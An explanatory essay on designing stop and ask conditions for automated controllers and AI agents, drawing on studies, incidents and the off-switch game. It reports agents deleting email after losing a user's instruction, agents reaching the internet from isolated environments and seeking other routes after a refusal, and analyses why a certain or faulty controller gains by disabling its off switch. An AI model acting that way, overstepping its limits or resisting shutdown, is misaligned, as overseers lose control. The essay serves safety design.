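The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. After compaction, the agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 that had kept it. This supports Yue's explanation as plausible, but it cannot show what happened in her inbox.

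Across a wider set of tasks, the summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Most of these tests used artificial histories, some assembled from separate conversations, but no method kept more than 28.6% of real instructions from software projects. Labelling an instruction as important helped, but one of the better methods still kept just 38% of the labelled instructions in tool-using sessions.

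*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models given rules such as "never email anyone outside the company". No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so the average may be higher than in ordinary use.

Chen also tested whether the problem comes from the model that acts or the one that writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A model may therefore seem obedient because it works from a good summary. Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 percentage points. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, presumably because the models had learned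 to respect those norms in training.

Agents can lose constraints when software shortens the text, even if it rewrites none of what remains. In one result from Wang and colleagues, a method that kept the five most recent exchanges word for word and dropped everything earlier lost virtually every instruction given at the start. This counts against the suggestion in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that the loss comes from rewriting rather than shortening.

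The remedy in both studies is to store instructions separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of instructions by using a small model to pick them out of the user's messages. In Chen's main tests, adding the rules back reduced violations to zero. Violations also did not rise for rules in the system message, which the software did not compact.

### Instructed and enforced conditions

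A stop condition given as an instruction works only if the controller still has it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Restoring a lost instruction meets only the first requirement, because the agent still decides whether to follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the instruction.

An enforced condition works outside the controller. Yue could have given the agent an account that could read email but not delete it. The agent then couldn't have deleted anything, even if it had lost, misunderstood or ignored her instruction. Killing the agent's processes was also an enforced stop, because it didn't require the agent to read or obey a message.

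Instructions are still useful because they take almost no effort to write and can express requirements that are hard to check mechanically. "Don't delete anything I might need" is a reasonable request, but no permission setting corresponds to it. An enforced version has to be cruder, such as blocking all deletions, and Yue would then have had to delete the unwanted emails herself or unlock the function later. Someone also has to build and maintain the enforcement.

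Enforcement can also have gaps. In 19 of Bouke's 22 incidents, agents could reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Blocking an action also doesn't make an agent stop. In a test of coding agents under strict permissions, the software blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials, and some agents then kept going until they ran out of time or produced wrong solutions. An agent under such restrictions still needs to be told to stop when an action is blocked, and it needs a working way to stop.

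An enforced stop can also cause harm if it doesn't leave the system in the safe state. Killing an email agent leaves the remaining emails where they are, but killing the server hall's controller might leave the cooling off. The company's stop switch should therefore disconnect the controller from the equipment and connect the backup thermostat in the same action. It should work without relying on the controller, which may be broken or, as the next section discusses, may have a reason to keep running.

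The company should also test the switch under the conditions in which it would have to use it. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that she blames for the failure. A test on a cool night with half the servers idle could similarly miss a problem, such as a thermostat that can hold the hall at 27 °C under a light load but not a full one.

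## Conditions for asking a person

A stop condition can work with nobody watching, but an ask condition needs a person who is available, understands the question and answers in time. Summer Yue gave her email agent an ask condition when she instructed it not to act until she told it to. A designer writing a good ask condition has to know when an answer is worth waiting for and whether the system can wait safely.

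### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how good the action would be for her.

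Suppose the cooling controller is considering postponing a pump overhaul. In thousands of dollars, this is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The expected values are:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- doing nothing: 0
- asking someone who knows the right answer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The person allows the action only when it is good, so the company keeps the gain and avoids the loss. If she instead gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth:

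0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. Even a poor adviser is worth asking here, because the controller is so unsure. The table shows how this changes with the probability of harm:

| Probability of harm | Acting | Asking someone who is always right | Asking pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
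| 30% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

In the first row, the best alternative to asking is doing nothing. In the last row, even a perfect answer adds only 0.2, or $200, which may not cover the engineer's time.

The game also shows why a controller might have a reason to keep running. A controller that is certain of its objective learns nothing from the person's decision, so if she might stop it by mistake, it scores higher by disabling the switch. It needs no built-in drive to survive, because it cannot achieve its objective while off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a controller never gains by bypassing a person who always decides correctly. If the controller also thinks the action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the switch working.

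A designer can't solve the problem by making the controller as uncertain as possible, because the controller would then be of little use. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made its work less valuable, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

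### What the result assumes

The result depends on several premises:

- The controller pursues what the person wants, and its uncertainty about this is realistic.
- The person knows whether the action is good and usually decides accordingly.
- Asking is free, and the answer arrives in time.
- The person's decision is the controller's only source of information about what she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation in their assumption that the robot can learn what a person wants only from that person. If there were another source, the robot might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

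They also give an example where the second premise fails. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive:

gain from asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the person presses the off switch at random, as a toddler might, S is zero and asking her cannot help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people make mistakes, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

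The person may also lack information that the controller has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

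| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So asking every time isn't best here, even though the person and the assistant have the same goal and the person reasons without error.

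If the request identifies the code, the problem disappears, and she can approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Giving the person only somewhat more information has less predictable effects, because the best policy can then be to ask her less often. For the pump, "Postpone the overhaul?" is a poor question if the controller also has a record that the last inspection found a worn seal.

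### Why an overconfident controller doesn't ask

Suppose the controller estimates a 1% chance of harm from postponing the overhaul when the real chance is 30%. Because its estimate is too low, it also undervalues asking, and calculates that an answer is worth at most 0.2. If a question costs 0.5 in staff time, the controller acts without asking, and the company's expected gain is 1 instead of the 6.5 it would get with a reliable answer.

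*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the same happens when the objective is wrong. In the example, an AI system has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it count a serious loss as a gain. The system is uncertain about one feature of what the person wants, but not about the part of its program that contains the error. In 5% of cases, it ignores every instruction and causes a loss of 50. That contributes −2.5 to the expected result, and since nothing in the game earns more than 2, the person's expected result cannot be positive.

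Carey then gives the system a shutdown command that it must obey regardless of what it calculates, which lets the person achieve an expected result of +0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the command works, it does, and the loss returns. Compensating the system for being off helps only if avoiding the button has some downside for it, because the faulty system will avoid the button for even a tiny gain.

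Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where every other assurance has failed, so it should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the controller's whole model of human wishes. He constructed his examples to make this point, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they do support enforcing some ask conditions outside the controller, as with stop conditions.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two reasons why an AI agent might not defer to a person. The agent might not value learning, or it might not be certain that the person's response would teach it her actual preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead builds deference into the reward by adding a small set of terms, which it proves sufficient in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

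### Choosing the trigger

Designers of real systems rarely have exact probabilities, so they rely on simpler triggers:

| Trigger | Example in the server hall | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Two forecasts of the hall's temperature disagree | Confident mistakes |
| Irreversibility | Deleting the maintenance records | Harm done before anyone reverses an action |
| Cost | Any purchase above $5,000 | Many purchases of $4,900 |
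| Novelty | Weather hotter than any in the records | Changes that no sensor measures |

Low confidence is a trigger for asking a person because it means a higher probability of harm. Irreversibility and cost are also triggers because they affect how large the harm could be, as is novelty, which is a reason to distrust the controller's estimate of the probability.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish escalation, in which an agent decides to ask a person, from a checkpoint, which pauses the work at a fixed step however confident the agent is. Escalation saves time when most cases are routine, but it relies on the agent to recognise the exceptions. A checkpoint also catches mistakes the agent is confident about, but it interrupts work that was going well. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action that depends on how hard it would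 be to undo in practice, so a manager's approval doesn't make a payment any easier to recover.

The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks actions on a forbidden list, approves low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. For the cooling controller, the gate might block switching off the temperature alarms, allow fan changes within a tested range, and send the pump overhaul to an engineer.

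### Calibrated asking

Confidence is a better trigger if someone has checked it against results. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, do this with a method called KnowNo, for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot should ask which. KnowNo works as follows:

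1. The language model lists up to four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Beforehand, the researchers run the model on 400 practice scenarios with known answers and record a score for each, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
4. They choose a cut-off, q, that is at least as large as most of these scores. For a 90% success rate, the basic formula takes the 361st smallest of the 400.
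5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the right option is among those kept in at least 90% of new scenarios on average. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model is often confident in wrong answers, the practice scores are high, which makes the cut-off more lenient, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter setting so that, with 99% confidence, one set of practice scenarios could serve for all later use. In their experiments,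 KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones and that people answer correctly. A cooling controller calibrated on winter questions would have no guarantee in a heat wave. The 90% target is also an average over all scenarios. If metal bowls appeared in 5% of them, the robot could get all of those wrong and still meet the target.

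### More confidence for graver actions

KnowNo's basic guarantee counts a ruined microwave and a misplaced spoon as one failure each. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose making the required confidence depend on the action. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without approval its delegation envelope. An action a is inside the envelope if:

probability that a meets all four conditions ≥ α(R(a))

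R(a) is the severity of the action, and the required confidence α never falls as severity rises. The four conditions are that the agent has understood the task, has used acceptable evidence, has followed a permitted method and has the authority to act. The agent asks a person at the boundary and must escalate or refrain from acting outside it.

In one example, an agent has to rebook a trip because an employee's meeting has moved. It may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin without approval if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it asks first if the increase is close to that limit. It always needs approval to change an international itinerary.

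Armesto and Kolb leave the function α open, but the value of asking suggests one. Suppose a reliable answer costs c and a mistake costs L. With confidence p that the action is right, acting alone risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. This is less than the cost of asking when:

p > 1 − c/L

If asking a person costs $50, the controller needs 90% confidence to act without asking when the action could lose $500, 99% for $5,000 and 99.9% for $50,000. It should never ask about an action that could lose less than $50. Like the cost rule for false and missed stops, this rule depends on someone's estimate of the possible loss, L.

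The envelope must also cover sequences of actions. Armesto and Kolb note that an institution may let someone draft a payment instruction or approve a payment but not do both in one workflow. A cap on total spending would likewise stop a controller from splitting a large purchase into small ones. Their paper makes a conceptual proposal but doesn't test it, and using the formula still requires an estimate of the probability. An overconfident controller would place too many actions inside the envelope.

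### When the supervisor should step in

Because such a controller doesn't request help, the supervisor also needs a rule for when to take over. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models an AI agent whose errors cluster because each error raises the rate of further errors, an effect that fades with time. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then be misled by the result.

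Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour (these numbers are invented). If human control is worthwhile whenever the rate is above 0.2, a person should take over for two hours after one error and for three hours after two errors in quick succession.

Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a policy for when to switch control and how much to check. In simulations, the learned policy scored better than leaving either the AI or the person permanently in charge. How often it put the person in charge depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that started under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when past errors had half their baseline influence, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. When the fixed cost of human control rose from 25% below its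 baseline to 25% above it, the person's share fell from 76.0% to 13.7%.

These percentages therefore don't transfer to a real workplace, though the advice to watch an agent more closely after an error probably does. In two sets of real agent records, error history improved predictions of later errors. This evidence is preliminary because one test contained only 52 errors and the labels were provisional. The model also assumes that the supervisor notices errors promptly and that checking works, and it doesn't cover emergencies that need an immediate stop.

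### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a vehicle asks a remote assistance worker to confirm that it may proceed and waits until someone answers. The workers advise the vehicles but don't drive them.

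829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Some signals were dark from noon, and for the first few hours the vehicles had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise far above the usual volume. Answers took longer, and some vehicles waited for them at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

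The vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that were counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that dark signals did not cause all of them, since the total may include stops for heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour. In over 96% of cases the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits that percentage. SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles.

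In its filing, Waymo mentions two vehicles that first responders had to move and declines to speculate about the wider effect on emergency services. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

The rule had been a reasonable precaution. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But each vehicle waited for confirmation where it stood, and stopping in a traffic lane is a poor safe state. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers answered requests might have mattered. He also speculated that poor queue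 management could have made delays grow faster than the staff shortage alone would explain.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces requests. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026, the company told city supervisors it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems. It declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it had per vehicle.

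### When every vehicle asks at once

In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave worldwide figures of about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Staffing in December may have been different. The following calculation uses these two figures, but everything else in it is invented.

Suppose each answer takes two minutes, so 70 workers can give 35 answers a minute. On a normal day, each vehicle sends one question for every two hours of driving. Together, the vehicles send about 25 questions a minute, and almost every vehicle gets an immediate answer.

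Now suppose a blackout makes 800 of the vehicles ask after every ten minutes of driving. If R is the number of minutes from question to answer, each of these vehicles asks once every 10 + R minutes, and the other 2,200 ask once every 120 + R minutes. The queue settles when questions arrive as fast as workers can answer them:

800 / (10 + R) + 2,200 / (120 + R) = 35

The solution is about 29 minutes, of which 27 are spent waiting in the queue. About 600 of the 800 vehicles would be standing still at any moment. About 430 vehicles elsewhere would also be standing still because they share the same workers.

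| Situation | Questions a minute if nobody had to queue | Answers a minute | Time in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 25 | 35 | almost none |
| Blackout | 85 | 35 | 27 minutes |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 85 | 70 | 3 minutes |
| Blackout, vehicles ask a tenth as often | 26 | 35 | almost none |

The normal staffing level works because vehicles usually have problems at different times. A blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Doubling the staff would still leave a queue, but a single decision covering the whole area would remove it. Answering the most urgent questions first would also help, because otherwise a vehicle blocking an ambulance waits 27 minutes.

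An ask condition needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. A cooling controller could keep the current settings for ten minutes and then hand over to the backup thermostat. A self-driving car at a dark intersection might pull over before asking, if there is room.

### Approval by habit

People can also fail by answering too readily. AI coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

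According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

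In the pump example, these rates remove most of the value of asking. If the person approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, asking is worth 1 + 0.136 × 6 ≈ 1.8, compared with 7 if the person is always right and 1 if the controller acts alone. At a 5% catch rate, asking is worth 1.3, so it isn't worthwhile if it takes staff time worth more than 0.3.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it used them to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

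Two other studies support this less directly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed code written by AI agents approved more of it as they gained experience. Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rose by roughly nine percentage points for each of three agents. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than one agent's code, but the study had too few such reviewers to be sure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, such as a request to run a script whose name didn't indicate what it contained.

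*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference for fewer checks. A refusal may not prevent the action, because agents tend to look for another way to do what the person refused.

The obvious remedy is to ask fewer and better questions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans may need changes more often, but they are also easier to judge than a line of code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, ask only about risky actions and make mistakes easy to undo. Anthropic's automatic check still asks a person in some cases, such as after blocking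 three actions in a row, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The server company could measure its staff's attention by occasionally sending them a request that they should refuse and that the controller would never carry out. If they approve most of these requests, the company can't rely on their approval to protect the servers and should block the most dangerous actions outright.

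## Why the speed of the loop matters

If people don't approve each action beforehand, they have to correct mistakes afterwards, and the cost of a mistake then depends on how fast the controller works. In the simplest case, harm builds up at a steady rate until someone stops it:

loss before correction = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the server company lets its controller buy electricity, and a mistake in the objective makes each purchase cost $20 too much. The supervisor needs 10 minutes to notice, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the purchases. In that half hour, a clerk with the same faulty instruction who makes one purchase every 10 minutes would lose $60, while a controller that makes 100 a minute would lose $60,000.

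Automation has made harm accumulate 1,000 times as fast, but the supervisor still takes just as long to notice, decide and act, so criticism comes too late, as Wiener warned. To keep the loss at $60, the supervisor would have to do all three within 1.8 seconds.

The harm from a delay doesn't always grow at a steady rate. If the cooling fails while the hall is at 27 °C, a supervisor can act within ten minutes without any harm being done. In other cases the later minutes do more harm, as in the Iberian blackout, where each disconnection led to the next while operators had to connect the voltage-reducing coils by hand.

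### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of old code on one server. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The fault developed over several years:

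1. The router once had a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer had a working stop condition.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed code for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg.
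4. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders however many the exchanges had already filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

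Knight could have corrected the fault before it cost anything. An internal system began emailing staff at 8:01 am, and trading didn't open until 9:30. The 97 emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding and acting. Their monitoring screen fell behind in heavy trading and didn't show the accounts' limits. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the large ones had come from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started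 on those as well.

The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short, or $6.65 billion in all. At a steady rate, these positions would have grown by $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in under a second. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of its final positions, so at that ratio a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000.

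A limit that low might have caused many false stops, since the account also held positions for other reasons. But a limit of $100 million would still have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million. The SEC also faults Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. That check could have exposed the fault at any position size.

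Knight knew about automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups used them for certain strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly review its controls. It paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement of the rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

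### Corrections that arrive late

Delay can also cause harm when the goal is right and the supervisor reads every report. Suppose someone corrects an error at regular steps, using a measurement that is d steps old:

next error = error − K × (error d steps ago)

K is the share of the reported error that each correction removes. The error dies out only if K is above zero and below 2 × cos(dπ / (2d + 1)), a result that Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. The limit on K falls quickly as the delay grows:

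| Delay in steps (d) | K must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

The limit is the smallest K at which the error can keep swinging indefinitely at a constant size. At that K, the swing repeats every 4d + 2 steps, and the old measurement lags the current error by just enough for each correction to sustain the swing. With a larger K, the swings grow.

In the server hall, suppose the controller's thermometer reads 1 °C too low, so the hall runs at 28 °C instead of 27 °C. Every hour, a technician measures the air with an accurate thermometer, and the supervisor changes the controller's target by the whole of the reported error, so K is 1. The controller reaches each new target within minutes. The table shows the true error in °C:

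| Age of the report | Start | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hour old | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two hours old | 1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | −7 | 11 |

With a current report, the supervisor can fix the problem in one adjustment. If the report is an hour old, she keeps correcting an error she has already removed, and the hall swings between 26 and 28 °C. If it is two hours old, the swings grow until the hall reaches 38 °C, six degrees above the limit. This happens even though her goal is right, the measurements are accurate and the controller carries out her instructions. A faster controller wouldn't help, because it would just make each outdated correction sooner.

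The supervisor can stabilize this loop by making smaller corrections. If she removes only a quarter of the reported error each time, the error falls below 0.1 °C within four hours and the overshoot never exceeds 0.14 °C, even with reports that are two hours old. She could also make one full correction and wait until a report shows its effect before making another. Both methods make her slower to correct a new fault, which increases the loss in the first formula, so she needs fresher reports to correct both quickly and safely.

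The same equation applies when many computers train one neural network without waiting for each other, so that some of them calculate corrections from an outdated copy. *At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Nacson and colleagues, 2019) derives the same limit, with K equal to the size of the training step times a measure of how sharply the training error curves around a solution. For long delays, the largest stable step is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. A delay of 32 steps reduces the largest stable step to about 1/41 of its size with no delay.

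They tested this on an image-recognition network that had already settled on a solution. They introduced a delay, continued training with different step sizes and recorded the largest one at which the network stayed at that solution. As predicted, this limit fell as the delay grew. Standard momentum, which carries part of each earlier correction into the next, lowered it further.

### Ways to slow the controller down

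A *rate limit* caps how much a controller may do or change in a given time, so it directly reduces the rate of harm. Industrial controllers commonly limit the rate, direction and size of their changes, as a commenter on the forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out. In the example where reports are two hours old, limiting changes to the target to 0.5 °C an hour would keep the hall between 26 and 28 °C.

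The cap also slows helpful actions. If part of the cooling fails and the controller may increase the remaining cooling only gradually, the air could pass 32 °C while spare capacity goes unused. The company could instead limit only how fast the controller may reduce cooling and let it increase cooling as fast as the equipment allows.

*Staged authority* means letting a controller do a little at first and more once it has worked well. Knight installed its new code in stages, on a few servers a day from 27 July. But the trading program that the code served didn't start until 1 August, so the early stages could not show how the code would handle real orders. A trial with two orders instead of 212 might have cost about $4 million, assuming the same average loss per order. Stages delay the benefits of a good controller, and they don't reveal problems that appear only at full scale. The confirmation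 requests from Waymo's taxis, for example, had worked in smaller power failures.

*Reversible steps* reduce the harm that remains after a correction. If an email agent moves messages to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, its owner has a month to notice a mistake. This uses more storage and keeps private messages on the server longer. Many actions can't be made reversible so easily. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but it couldn't get back what it had paid for them.

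*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* proposes a broader restriction, a moratorium on autonomous systems with no person in the loop, especially AI used to improve itself or train other AI. One reader objected that the proposal improves safety mainly by crippling what the systems can do. The author agreed that most AI safety policies work this way and defended the moratorium, claiming only that it would improve safety marginally.

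### Circuit breakers

An automatic pause stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to decide. Stock and futures exchanges call these pauses circuit breakers.

One of them seems to have worked on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. One selling program had sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth some $1.9 billion, while prices fell rapidly. At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

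The five-second pause was too short for most people to work out what was happening, but it gave new orders time to arrive. According to the industry association FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

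China's stock market circuit breaker did much worse. According to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), it halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. It ended trading for the day on 4 January 2016, its first day in use, and again on 7 January, half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended it that evening.

According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect". Investors who expected a halt sold before it could trap them, which brought the halt closer. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to news. Other factors contributed to the fall, including the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major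 shareholders, so it is hard to say how much of it the breaker caused.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. In the model, investors dislike being unable to trade during a halt, so prices become more volatile as they near the threshold. US trading data showed the same pattern. This supports the model but doesn't prove that the breaker causes the volatility, because a market close to its breaker has already fallen a long way and might be volatile anyway.

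The threshold also matters. China's breaker would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to BOFIT. The US breaker, which first halts trading after a fall of 7%, stopped the market four times in ten days in March 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen of MIT saw no obvious signs then that the market had stopped working properly. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, and halts based on direct evidence of disorder as well as on price.

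A pause can backfire in this way only if those it affects can predict it and gain by acting first. An electric motor can't do that, but a trading program could, and so could an AI agent that has learned that a pause will interrupt its task.

### When protection must act faster than people

Some harm develops too quickly for any person to prevent, and then a delay added for safety can do damage. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

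| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | 44 to 45 mph | The classification keeps changing, and the software doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The hold ends, an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
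| 0.02 | 39 mph | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second hold, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. But the car didn't alert her when the hold began, and she had been looking down at her phone. If the software then calculated that it could no longer avoid a crash, it didn't brake hard to make the crash less severe. Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was switched off during Uber's tests.

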